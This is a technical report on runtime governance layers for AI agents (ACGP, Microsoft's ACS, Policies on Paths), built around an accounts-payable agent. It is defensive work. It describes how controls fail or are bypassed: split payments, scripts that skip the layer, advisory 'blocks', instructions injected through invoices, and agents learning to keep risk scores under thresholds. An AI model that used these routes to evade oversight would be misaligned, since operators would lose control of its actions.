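# Runtime governance of AI agents: defining interventions, tripwires and thresholds

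## What a runtime governance layer does

A runtime governance layer is software that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and decides whether it goes ahead, is changed, waits for a person or is stopped. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, email or payment services. The layer runs outside the model while the agent is working, and it rules on individual actions, such as a specific payment, email or deletion. Several companies and open-source projects now publish specifications for such layers, but they use terms differently. For example, "block" can mean that the software prevented a payment or only that it advised against it.

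A company might let an agent handle its accounts payable. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, looks up suppliers in the company's database and pays them through a payment service. Suppose it proposes to pay a $30,000 invoice from a supplier that someone added to the database the day before. The agent holds valid credentials for the payment service, and the amount matches the invoice. The payment may be legitimate, but it also fits a familiar fraud, in which a criminal gets a fake supplier into the database and bills for work that nobody did.

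### One turn of the loop

Around the model sits an ordinary program, the host, which runs a loop. For the invoice, one turn goes like this:

1. **Input.** The host receives the task and the new invoice.
2. **Model call.** The host sends the model its instructions, the invoice, the conversation so far and a description of the tools it may use.
3. **Proposed tool call.** The model returns a structured request: call the payment tool, with this supplier, this account and $30,000.
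4. **Result.** The host calls the payment service, gets a confirmation and adds it to what the model will read on the next turn.

No money has moved between steps 3 and 4, because the model can only output a payment request and the host makes the payment. A layer that the host consults just before the tool call can still prevent the payment, so that moment matters most for actions like this one.

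A runtime governance layer can check an agent at several points in its loop. The Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification from Microsoft, defines eight interception points where the host consults the layer: at the agent's startup and shutdown, at the input and the final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. The usefulness of a check after a tool call depends on the tool. It comes too late to stop a payment, but after a database lookup it can still keep the record from the model. For example, a rule in Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) inspects a customer record after a bank's support agent has fetched it, and refuses to pass it on if it is in a sensitive risk category.

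### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers distinguish between the policy decision point, which determines what should happen to an action, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. According to the ACS README, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, ACS makes the decision and the host enforces it.

The host assembles a snapshot, a structured record of the proposed action and anything else a rule may need, such as earlier tool calls or approvals. ACS puts the snapshot into a standard form, runs any classifiers the policy requires, queries a policy engine and returns a verdict. It keeps no memory between calls. If the host leaves out the date the supplier entered the database, no rule about new suppliers can catch the $30,000 payment.

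The verdict is only a value that the host receives. In Microsoft's introductory example, a Python program asks ACS about an email to an outside address and gets back `deny`. If the program ignores that answer, the denial is not enforced. The *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, the library that a Python host installs, also offers wrappers for tools. In enforcing mode, a wrapper raises an exception if the verdict before the call is `deny`, and the tool does not run.

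The other specification that recurs throughout this report, the Agentic Cognitive Governance Protocol (ACGP), divides the work differently. In ACGP's *Core Concepts & Terminology* (2026), a library attached to the agent first runs quick, fixed checks. If these settle the matter, the library acts on the result; otherwise it sends a record of the step to a separate component, the Governance Steward, which evaluates it and returns a decision for the library to carry out. The library is always the enforcement point and sometimes also the decision point. BIAN's *Architecture*, which describes the banking-standards body's own agent protocol, separates decision from execution more strictly, placing them in different domains with their own interfaces and permissions.

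An organisation can have a good decision point and still control very little. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, describes companies that score risk, classify data and detect anomalies, but whose workflows continue because those findings aren't connected to anything that can interrupt them. The article claims that most enterprise deployments are in this position, but it gives no survey figures, so this is an informed opinion.

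Partial enforcement is harder to spot. The bank-support agent in Microsoft's demonstration had a working authorisation check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records came later and never called it. Tests of the check itself would have passed. An accounts-payable team could make the same mistake by guarding the tool that pays invoices and forgetting the one that issues refunds.

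Enforcement can also happen outside the host. Aviatrix says its *Containment plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* translates an ACS policy file into network firewall rules, so the network can refuse a connection whatever the host does. A firewall can block unapproved destinations, but the payment service is approved, and rules based only on destination cannot distinguish good invoices from bad ones.

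### A "block" that does not block

Suppose that the company's log contains this line, simplified here:

```
agent=accounts-payable  action=pay_invoice  amount=30000 USD  supplier_age_days=1  decision=block
```

Under ACGP, a `block` decision does not necessarily stop the payment, because the protocol defines `block` differently for its two execution modes. In active mode, the layer denies the action. In passive mode, `block` is an "advisory deny", and the host can still pay. Passive mode is the default and applies whenever the session's settings omit the mode. Even `halt`, the protocol's kill switch, is only a signal in passive mode.

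An advisory mode is useful because it lets a team see what its rules would have refused before enforcing them. But it makes the log harder to interpret, because the mode does not affect how ACGP reaches its decision. The same rules and the same invoice produce the same `block` whether or not it is enforced. The message that opens a session specifies the mode, and a later update can change it. Finding out whether the $30,000 left the account therefore requires the log line above, the session's mode at that moment and, ideally, the payment service's own record. ACGP requires an audit trail when a session drops from active to passive, but a session that began as passive has no such change to record.

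Neither ACGP's default setting nor its published Python package stops an agent before it makes a mistake, although the project's home page is headlined *Stop Your AI Agent Before It Makes a $50,000 Mistake*. According to MeaningStack's *ACGP*, the page for version 0.1.4 of the package, the wrapper runs the agent first, then queues a record of the run. A background process sends off the queue every five seconds by default, and a score comes back later. MeaningStack presents this as an advantage because the agent never waits. The payment instruction for the invoice would therefore go out before it was scored, and switching to active mode could not help, because the wrapper does not hold actions back. The package has a 2025 copyright notice and states no specification version, so it may be older than the current specification, which puts evaluation before the action.

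Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) requires the host to block any action that receives a `deny`, and an error inside ACS also produces a `deny`. But ACS relies on the host to do the blocking, and the Python library has its own setting for whether to enforce, so a `deny` in the log doesn't by itself show that the action was blocked.

### Training, prompts, permissions and monitoring

Training is another control on whether the agent pays a fraudulent invoice. It happens before the agent sees this supplier, and it makes the model less likely to propose a bad payment but does not rule one out. The layer acts after the model proposes a payment, and it can refuse the payment whatever the reason for the proposal.

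A system prompt, the standing instructions that the host gives the model, is closer in time but has a structural weakness. Microsoft points out that these instructions sit in the same stream of text as user messages, retrieved documents and anything an attacker has inserted. The prompt may include "Never pay a new supplier without approval", but an invoice the agent reads may include a sentence that contradicts it.

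Microsoft compared the two approaches on its demonstration bank agent. On 72 synthetic prompts about sensitive accounts, the agent broke the authorisation rule in 8% of cases. A hardened prompt reduced this to 6%, and a fixed ACS rule reduced it to zero. If those percentages cover all 72 prompts, the hardened prompt reduced the number of failures from about six to four. A second test used 120 requests, some from people claiming unproven authority. The hardened prompt and a classifier running under ACS both eliminated violations, but the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the prompt, compared with 27% with either the classifier or no added control. In this small test, the prompt stopped bad actions by obstructing more of the good ones. Microsoft built the agent, the tests and the control, and it presents the results as an illustration, not a benchmark.

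Ordinary access control is narrower than the governance layer because it checks only whether a credential may use a resource. The accounts-payable agent may use the payment service, so the $30,000 payment passes, even though the combination of amount, recipient and timing makes it doubtful. A permission system could in principle consider these factors, but Microsoft argues that general-purpose policy engines have no model of an agent's loop and do not define when to consult them, what information to collect or how to carry out their decisions. ACS uses such engines to evaluate its rules and supplies the missing parts.

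Monitoring examines what has already happened, so it can establish who approved the supplier and help recover the money. According to the ISACA article, some checks can run afterwards, for tuning or detecting anomalies, and the design problem is deciding which must finish before the action does. It is fairly clear that checks on an irreversible payment should finish first, but delaying a search of public web pages may do more harm than good.

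### Two words with other meanings

AI developers also use "tripwire" and "threshold" in their safety frameworks, where the terms refer to what a model can do in general. A developer may decide, for example, that a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks requires stronger safeguards before release. When a model crosses one of these limits, the company decides what to do. Computer-security staff use "tripwire" for bait, such as a planted password that no legitimate user would touch.

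In runtime governance, tripwires and thresholds apply to single actions or runs. A tripwire is a condition that triggers a fixed response regardless of the action's score. For example, every first payment to a new supplier may have to wait for a person to review it. A threshold is a limit on a score or a count, such as a risk score above which every action waits for review. The $30,000 invoice could meet either condition, both or neither, even when the model behind the agent is far below any developer's capability limit.

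### ACGP and ACS

The two specifications cover much of the same ground with different words.

| | ACGP | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| What the layer receives | Cognitive Trace | Snapshot |
| Where the policy is set down | Reflection Blueprint | Manifest, with rules in a policy language such as Rego or Cedar |
| What decides | Governance Steward, or the local library | ACS runtime |
| What enforces | Local library | Host |
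| Word for refusing one action | `block` | `deny` |

An "intervention" in ACGP, which is the decision about an action, is easy to confuse with an "intervention point" in ACS, which is a place in the loop. ACGP gives each step a quality score that covers the agent's reasoning as well as its action, while ACS has no built-in score and leaves the judgement to the rules and classifiers specified in the policy.

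ACGP comes from an open project, and MeaningStack develops and maintains the project's Python package. In May 2026 the specification was at v1.0.0-alpha.2, and its core document had last been updated on 12 March. The specification consists of seven documents under a Creative Commons licence, and the project warns that breaking changes may come before a stable release. ACGP (2026), a draft from January, used "ACL tiers" for the risk classes now called Governance Tiers and numbered the documents differently. The project's status page lists no adopters, and a search found no organisation that reports running ACGP in production.

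Microsoft (2026) announced ACS on 2 June as part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. In mid-2026 the manifest format was at version 0.3.1-beta, under the MIT licence, and Microsoft labels the whole a public preview whose details may change. The README for the toolkit's copy of ACS, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, lists several differences from the original, including a fifth verdict, `transform`, which replaces the original's method of altering content. Both the copy and the original are numbered 0.3.1-beta, so readers cannot tell from the version number alone what an implementation does.

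Evidence that ACS has been adopted is thin. Microsoft's documentation quotes supportive statements from partners. IBM, KPMG and Aviatrix describe experience with the specification, which KPMG and Aviatrix say they gained during a private preview, but none of the three says how many agents or actions it controls. Geordie, which sells agent-security software, says its product can import and export policies in ACS formats. On 24 August 2026, the .NET package, *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.1*, showed only 215 downloads for its latest version and 118 for the one before, and no popular GitHub repository used it. ACS is also available in other languages, and downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company can download a package once and deploy it widely, or download it repeatedly in automated tests.

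## Choosing which actions are governed and where they are checked

Before a team can write a rule about the $30,000 invoice, it has to choose the unit of evaluation, which is how much of the agent's work each check covers.

The smallest unit a check can examine is a single tool call, such as a $30,000 payment to a supplier's account. A check on the call alone can enforce a limit on the amount or a list of approved accounts. The next unit, a step with its context, adds facts from outside the call, such as when the supplier was added to the database and whether anyone has approved the invoice. The largest unit is the whole path, everything the agent has done since the task began. The payment looks much more suspicious if the path shows that the agent itself created the supplier record twenty steps earlier, following instructions in an email.

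Evaluating larger units catches more problems, but the layer has to collect and store more data. The team also decides what counts as a step. If the agent writes a script that makes forty payments and the host runs it as one tool call, the layer evaluates all forty payments as a single step.

The list of governed actions should usually include more than the dangerous ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes tool calls, data accesses, delegations to other agents, requests for human oversight and the final output in the behaviour to govern. For the accounts-payable agent, reading suppliers' bank details belongs on the list even if the layer always allows it, because a rule about a later email may depend on whether the agent has read them.

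### The Policies on Paths model

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) sets out a formal model that takes the whole path as its unit. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its authors work at Kyvvu, which develops the policy engine the paper uses as its reference implementation.

A path is a sequence of steps, and each step has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent, which produces its own path. A person's approval is also a step in the path, so rules evaluated later can check for it.

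Before the agent takes its next step, each policy *j* receives four inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

- **A** is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- **P_i** is the path up to step *i*.
- **s\*** is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
- **Σ** is the shared governance state, which holds facts about what all the organisation's agents have done.

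The number is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case of the model that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. If a language model helps to judge an action, its answer counts as one more step in the path and stays outside the policy function. One of the paper's examples doesn't quite meet the reproducibility requirement. According to the paper, a rule that restricts an agent to certain hours depends only on the agent's identity, but its result also changes with the time of day. An auditor could reproduce the result only if the layer had stored the time. The paper also lists this rule among those that an engine can evaluate once, before the task starts. A task that began just before the permitted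 hours ended could then keep paying suppliers after they ended.

The policy engine then combines the numbers into one violation score:

```
v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)
```

Two policies that return 0.75 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. Kaptein and colleagues describe this score as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, but that is correct only if the violations are independent. Violations of two rules that both react to new suppliers are not independent. Low scores also add up, so ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies could block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

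A decision function, δ, turns the score into an intervention. The engine allows the action, pauses it to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks it, which in this model also ends the task. Each organisation sets the score thresholds between these outcomes. Blocking every action would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so the paper's goal is to maximise the useful work a fleet of agents does within a fixed budget of expected violations.

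Paths can run to thousands of steps, and rereading one before every action would be slow. The engine therefore keeps a short summary of each task and updates it after each step. The summary holds facts such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has given approval and the number of steps taken. The shared state Σ provides a similar summary across agents. A bank may need this shared state to keep its advisory and trading sides apart, because two agents can together breach that barrier while each stays within its own permissions.

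A summary can leave out too much. The paper's example approval rule is satisfied by a human approval anywhere in the path. An agent that got approval for a $400 refund at step 3 could then pay the $30,000 invoice at step 9. To prevent this, the summary has to record which invoice, payee and amount the person approved.

### A breach made of two permitted steps

Kaptein and colleagues give an example of a breach that depends on what the agent did earlier, in which an agent reads a database and then sends an external email. Their policy against data leaks gives any external message a score equal to the highest sensitivity of the data read so far, divided by the maximum on the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 4 and suppliers' bank details rate 3, an external email sent after the agent reads those details scores at least 0.75.

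| Step | Proposed action | Highest sensitivity read so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read suppliers' bank details | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Email an outside address | 3 | 0.75 |

If the agent had not read the bank details, the same email would have scored 0. A check that receives only the email call gets the same input in both cases, so it must allow both emails or refuse both. A content filter could detect an account number in the text, but it might miss the same information in a paraphrase or an encoded attachment.

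The path rule also has a weakness. Its result depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains, so a harmless reply about a due date gets the same 0.75 as a list of account numbers.

*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock on the blog of the network-services company Cloudflare, removes an agent's capabilities instead of scoring its actions. Under its "Trust Ratchet", a task that reads protected data permanently loses certain permissions. In one example, a finance agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with its company's ledgers and posts a summary to an internal channel. Once the agent reads protected data, it can no longer contact the processor or vendor support, but it can still post the summary.

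The host holds back the protected data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. Otherwise the agent could receive the data while an old connection to the outside was still open. Silverlock accepts that a policy this broad will also refuse harmless actions.

### The eight ACS interception points

A team using ACS chooses where to place each check from a fixed set of interception points. The timings below come from Microsoft's documentation, and the checks are examples for the accounts-payable agent.

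| Interception point | When the host calls ACS | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Does the agent have a registered owner? |
| `input` | After the host assembles the user or system input | Does the request come from someone in finance? |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its prompt | Does the prompt contain bank details that the model doesn't need? |
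| `post_model_call` | After the model responds | Does one response propose several payments to the same supplier? |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Is this payment above the limit and unapproved? |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | Does the invoice text contain instructions to the agent? |
| `output` | Before the final response goes out | Does the summary reveal account numbers? |
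| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Does the total paid match the approved invoices? |

It is easy to put a check in the wrong place. If the agent fetches invoices from a mailbox during its run, their text arrives as a tool result, so a scan for malicious instructions at `input` will miss it. A check at `pre_tool_call` can miss a payment split in two, because it evaluates one call at a time. A check at `post_model_call` can compare the two payments if the model proposes them in the same response.

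At each point, ACS assembles a standard input for the policy. For the invoice, it might look like this, with invented values in the layout that Microsoft describes:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "supplier": "S-2041", "amount": 30000, "currency": "USD" }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "supplier_age_days": 1,
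    "approval": null,
    "paid_to_supplier_today": 0
  },
  "annotations": { "invoice_fraud": 0.62 },
  "tool": { "name": "pay_invoice", "clearance": ["confidential"] }
}
```

`policy_target` is the value the policy evaluates, here the arguments of the payment call. `snapshot` holds the context from the host (shortened here), `annotations` holds the results of any classifiers or language-model judges that ran before the policy, and `tool` describes the tool.

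The payment arguments are less trustworthy than the supplier's age that the host looks up in the database, because the model wrote the arguments, possibly after reading a fraudulent invoice. A rule about new suppliers should therefore use the age in the snapshot and ignore any date that the model supplies.

ACS has no session memory, so the snapshot must also contain any history that a rule needs. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes labels that a host can use to track sensitive data. With them, a rule against the read-then-email breach could work as follows:

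1. The agent reads the bank details, and the host calls ACS at `post_tool_call`. The verdict includes the label `confidential`.
2. The host stores that label with the data.
3. The agent proposes an email. The host calls ACS at `pre_tool_call` and puts the stored label in the snapshot.
4. The policy compares the label with the email tool's clearance and returns `deny`.

ACS makes the decisions in steps 1 and 4, but the host has to keep the label between those steps. If the host loses it, the email can be sent. An incomplete snapshot does not always cause an error. For example, a rule that adds up an empty list of earlier payments will get a total of zero and continue without an error. Policy authors can reduce this risk by denying the action when a required field is missing.

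ACS is stateless, but it can enforce rules that depend on an agent's history if the host includes that history in the snapshot. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, a separate specification for controlling agents, argues that stateless engines cannot enforce such rules because they evaluate each request in isolation. This is true if the engine receives only the current request.

### Which norms suit a runtime check

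Some of a company's norms do not suit a runtime check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for assigning each norm to design, runtime enforcement or later review. A norm is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if it passes four tests, applied here to two norms for the accounts-payable agent.

| Test | "No payment above $25,000 without approval" | "Treat suppliers fairly" |
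|---|---|---|
| Can the layer observe the event before it happens? | Yes. The amount is in the tool call, and the host can look up the approval. | Rarely. Unfairness tends to appear across many decisions, such as which suppliers are always paid late. |
| Is the rule determinate enough? | Yes, once the company defines "payment" and "approval". | No. People can reasonably disagree about whether paying small suppliers first is fair. |
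| Is the intervention tolerable? | Usually. The supplier waits while someone reviews the invoice. | It is unclear which action the layer should stop. |
| Would a later review come too late? | Often. Money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. | Usually not. The company can find a pattern of late payment and correct it. |

The first norm passes, and the layer should hold the $30,000 payment until someone approves it. Koch reaches the same result for a purchasing agent that needs human approval above EUR 5,000. Koch rates fair supplier ranking low for runtime enforcement and would handle it through ranking design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

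A company could replace the second norm with a more precise rule, such as "pay undisputed invoices in order of due date". The layer could enforce that, but an agent could follow it and still treat suppliers unfairly in other ways. Koch warns about translations that narrow a broad requirement into a misleading rule.

The method also requires a team to write each control in a standard form before scoring it. For the payment norm, the entries could be:

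- **Who acts:** the accounts-payable agent
- **Action:** make a payment
- **Resource:** the company's bank account
- **Condition:** the amount is above $25,000 and nobody has approved this invoice
- **Decision:** escalate
- **Evidence:** the approver's identity, the time and the invoice approved
- **Owner:** the head of finance

Koch calls the criteria heuristic and has not tested the method on real deployments, so it is not known whether two teams would score a norm the same way. The paper's scoring table also has no row for whether an intervention is tolerable, so a team that uses only the table could approve a control that stops hundreds of routine payments a day.

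### Counters and agent identity

An agent could get around the $25,000 rule by splitting the $30,000 invoice into two payments of $15,000. To catch this, the layer needs to keep a running total of payments, and the rule has to specify whose payments count toward it.

Suppose the company limits the agent to $25,000 of unapproved payments a day, and the host opens a new session for each task. If the layer keeps a separate total for each session, the agent can make two payments totaling $30,000 in separate sessions, because the total starts from zero each time. If the layer keeps one total for the agent across sessions, the second payment takes that total over the limit.

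ACGP's *Agent Principal Identity* (2026) requires the second approach. Rate limits, intervention history and "trust debt", a running measure of how much intervention an agent has needed, must all be tied to a stable identifier called `agent_id`. An implementation that ties trust debt or rate limits to a session does not conform. The host or operator must assign the identifier, because an agent that could choose its own could clear its record by changing it. Implementations must not use `agent_label`, the display name shown in dashboards, as the identifier.

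Despite this rule, the problem returns if a host issues a new `agent_id` for each session, which ACGP advises against but does not prohibit. An `agent_id` also does not prove identity. If another program can present the same value, it can use up the agent's allowance or add to its record, so the company still needs to authenticate whatever is making the request.

Some limits can't be enforced by tracking each agent's total separately, even if every agent has a stable identity. If two agents each pay the new supplier $15,000, neither exceeds $25,000, but the supplier receives $30,000. A limit on payments to one supplier needs a total for that supplier across all agents, and that total belongs in the shared state Σ.

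A shared total can also fail when two payments arrive together, because the layer may check both against the old total before it records either. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's engine, whose shared state can lag briefly behind events, may miss violations when many agents run at once. Silverlock avoids this for the Trust Ratchet by applying updates to its state one at a time. The layer could do the same for a payment limit, reserving each amount before it allows the payment.

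Some state should last only as long as the task. In Silverlock's model, a new task can regain permissions that an earlier one lost, because it hasn't read the protected data. If someone passes that data to the new task, the data keeps its classification and the new task starts under restrictions. A daily payment total should carry over between tasks, because resetting it with each one would stop it from tracking the whole day's payments.

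### Complete mediation

These checks apply only to actions that the host routes through the layer. Security engineers call it complete mediation when every relevant action must pass through the control.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish between voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine itself and may skip the call, and enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the engine. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee. In describing Kyvvu's product, they say that agents call the engine before each step, but not how hard it would be for an agent to skip the call.

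*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal proof that no request can bypass its governance layer for robots. The proof assumes that the robot's execution system accepts commands only from the layer's output, so any command that reaches the system must have passed the checks. The argument is valid, but in practice it is difficult to show that commands cannot reach the system any other way.

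The same paper reports that its simulation logs contained no requests that bypassed the checks. But these logs recorded the governance layer's own decisions, so an action that avoided the layer might not appear in them. Complete mediation also doesn't guarantee that the checks are correct. In the main experiment, the framework intercepted about 96% of unauthorised actions.

The accounts-payable agent could move the company's money in several ways. It might use the payment tool, issue a refund, change the bank details on a supplier that already has a scheduled payment, or ask another agent to pay. If it can run code, it might write a script that contacts the payment service directly. Kaptein and colleagues consider this last case an open problem and recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access.

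Silverlock recommends enforcement both in the host and on the network, so a request that gets past a faulty tool check must still satisfy the network's rules. Because the network usually can't evaluate the payment itself, the company should also keep the payment credentials where only the guarded tool can use them.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* describes the engine as the single enforcement point for "all governed agent actions", which excludes any action taken through a tool not connected to it. A company can look for such gaps by comparing the payment service's records with the layer's decision records. If the agent made a payment that has no matching decision, either the payment bypassed the layer or the layer's logging is faulty.

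## Defining what each intervention does

When the layer catches the $30,000 payment, it returns a decision such as `block` to the host. The effect of `block` on the rest of the task depends on the system. Suppose the payment is for the tenth of forty invoices in one task. An enforced `block` in ACGP refuses the payment, and the agent goes on to the eleventh invoice. In the Policies on Paths model of Kaptein and colleagues, Block also ends the task, so the remaining thirty invoices go unpaid until someone restarts it. A team that copies a rule from one system to the other still stops the fraud, but changes whether the agent continues with the remaining invoices.

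### A template for interventions

Two teams will read an intervention the same way only if its definition settles six things:

- **Pending action:** whether it runs, runs in a changed form, waits or never runs
- **Scope:** whether the intervention covers this action, the agent's run or the agent in every run
- **Next move:** who has to act before anything else happens
- **Message:** what the model reads about the decision
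- **End:** which event closes the intervention
- **Record:** what the decision record holds besides the action, the policy version and the outcomes of the checks

These are workable definitions for the six interventions:

| | Pending action | Scope | Next move | Message | End | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | Runs as proposed | This action | The host runs the tool | The tool's result | The tool returns | The result |
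| **Warn** | Runs as proposed | This action | The host runs the tool | The result, plus the warning if the policy sends it to the agent | The tool returns | The warning and who received it |
| **Modify** | Runs in a changed form; the original never runs | This action | The host applies the change, or the agent resubmits | What changed and why | The changed action runs, or the layer refuses it | Both versions and the source of the change |
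| **Escalate** | Waits | This action | A reviewer decides | The action is waiting; do not propose it again | Approval, refusal or timeout | The reviewer, the decision and the time |
| **Block** | Never runs | This action | The agent chooses another step | The refusal and a reason | At once; a new proposal gets a new evaluation | The rule that refused it |
| **Halt** | Never runs | This run and any new run by the same agent | An operator investigates | Nothing, because the model gets no further turn | A named person releases the agent | The trigger, any unfinished actions and who released the agent |

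A team can choose other definitions, but it should fill in every cell. Warn, for example, lets the payment through just as allow does. A warning about the new supplier helps only if someone reads it in time, so the team has to name the reader in the definition.

The message matters most after a block, because the model uses it to choose its next step. An agent that receives only "refused" may propose the same payment repeatedly. The message "payments above $25,000 need approval" lets the agent ask for approval, but also reveals that two payments of $15,000 might get through. A better message gives the permitted next step, such as "ask finance to approve this invoice". The running total described earlier must still catch split payments, since the model may ignore the message.

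ACGP's *Messages & Wire Protocol* (2026) requires the decision sent to the agent to include a written message. The specification's example also includes the risk score and current thresholds, which would show an agent how close it came to a refusal. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to keep each step under the threshold and still reach a prohibited result. In March 2026, they thought it reasonable to assume that agents did not yet do this, but called the assumption fragile. The host can keep the scores in the decision record and pass only the reason for the decision to the model.

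*Agent Control Specification (ACS)* leaves it to the host to decide what to tell the agent about a verdict. A verdict can include a short reason code and a text message, and the message is for the host. Two hosts running the same policy can therefore give their agents quite different explanations.

The modify intervention needs care because it can change what the company has agreed to do. Removing account numbers from an email usually leaves it usable, but cutting a payment from $30,000 to $25,000 to fit a limit leaves the invoice partly unpaid. By default, ACS telemetry omits tool arguments and transformed values to keep sensitive data out of the logs, so the logs show that an action changed but not how. The host has to store the original and changed versions itself. The definition should also state whether the layer checks the changed action again before it runs, since it is a new action.

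A halt can leave work half done. If an agent stops after making a payment but before recording it in the ledger, the company's books are wrong until someone corrects them. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* defines its kill switch as agent termination "with step handoff and compensation". Compensation is the usual software term for an action that reverses an earlier one, such as a refund.

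The instruction to halt may also fail to take effect. In IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a work-in-progress Internet-Draft, one component decides to stop the agent, others carry the instruction, and each enforcement point may apply it, refuse it or fail to apply it. If several programs can enforce a halt on the accounts-payable agent, the record should include a confirmation from each.

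### What a monitor can enforce

A layer that could only halt the agent would be simpler to build, but there are policies it could not enforce. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses a monitor that watches a program's steps and has one power, which is to end the program when the next step would break the policy. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are policies where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing that follows can repair it. If P is the set of acceptable runs, σ is a run and σ[1..i] is its first i steps, then P is a safety property when:

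```
σ ∉ P  ⇒  there is an i such that σ[1..i] followed by τ ∉ P, for every continuation τ
```

"No payment above $25,000 without earlier approval" is a safety property, because once an unapproved payment goes out, no later step makes the run acceptable. "Every payment gets a ledger entry" is not a safety property, because the entry may still come after the payment. A monitor that can only halt runs cannot enforce the ledger rule well. If it halts a run before the payment, it also stops runs that would have complied, and if it halts afterwards, the entry never gets written.

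Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker gave the monitor more powers in *Edit Automata* (2005). They model the monitor as a machine that reads the sequence of actions a program proposes and outputs the sequence that takes effect. A truncation automaton can only end the sequence. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both.

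The monitor has to meet two conditions. It must be sound, which means that its output always obeys the policy. It must also be transparent, so if the proposed sequence already obeys the policy, the output has to be equivalent to it. An edit automaton can meet both for the ledger rule by delaying the payment:

| The agent proposes | The monitor | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $30,000 | Suppresses the payment and remembers it | Nothing yet |
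| Post the ledger entry | Inserts the remembered payment, then passes the entry | The payment and the entry |

If the agent never proposes the entry, the payment never goes out.

An edit automaton's extra power comes from being able to delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that if the monitor must pass on each acceptable action at once, and any sequence of actions is possible, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. If it may hold actions back and release an equivalent sequence later, it can enforce any property of finite runs that it can compute, provided doing nothing is acceptable.

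The interventions correspond roughly to these powers. A halt is truncation and a block is suppression. To modify an action, the layer suppresses the original and inserts a replacement. To escalate, it suppresses the action and inserts it later if a person approves.

The theory fits agents imperfectly because the delay affects the agent. The accounts-payable agent may need the payment's confirmation number to write the ledger entry. If the monitor holds the payment until the entry arrives, neither can happen. The monitor could return an invented number, but then the agent would be working from false information.

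Changing the tools can solve this. If the payment service reserves the money first and transfers it later, the agent can put the reservation number in the ledger entry, and the layer can release the transfer once the entry exists. The layer could instead write missing entries itself, but it would need its own access to the ledger and could make mistakes there.

### The words that systems use

The table below matches the six interventions to the terms used in ACGP, Microsoft's ACS and Policies on Paths. The matches are approximate, and a dash means the system has no separate term.

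| Intervention | ACGP | ACS | Policies on Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | `ok` | `allow` | Pass |
| Warn | `ok` plus the flag | `warn` | — |
| Modify | `nudge` with modifications | `transform` | — |
| Escalate | `escalate` | `escalate` | Steer, when it asks for approval |
| Block | `block` | `deny` | — |
| Halt | `halt` | — | Block |

In ACGP, the flag is a separate marker that can accompany any decision. `flag` is not a valid decision by itself, so a flagged payment that the layer would otherwise allow appears as `ok` with `flagged: true`. The flag marks the action for review and adds to the agent's trust debt, but it must not by itself refuse, suspend or end anything. A finance manager who hears that the layer "flagged" the $30,000 invoice may assume the money is still in the account when the agent has already paid the invoice.

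In Policies on Paths, Steer can also mean a hint to the agent or an alert to someone responsible, so a log that contains only "Steer" doesn't show whether a person saw the payment.

ACS has no verdict that ends a run. Its `deny` refuses whatever the host is about to do at the current interception point, so its scope varies. At `agent_startup` it prevents the whole session, and at `pre_tool_call` it prevents one tool call, such as a payment. At `post_tool_call` the payment has already gone through, and if the host withholds the result, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and make it again. A rule at that point should hide the sensitive parts of the result but still let the agent see that the payment succeeded.

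A team that needs a halt under ACS has to build it in the host, for example by reserving one reason code that makes the host end the run. An `escalate` also depends on the host, which must send the action to an approval service or refuse it if none is available. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a host that handles `allow`, `transform` and `deny`, so a team that starts from that example still has to decide what its host does with `warn` and `escalate`.

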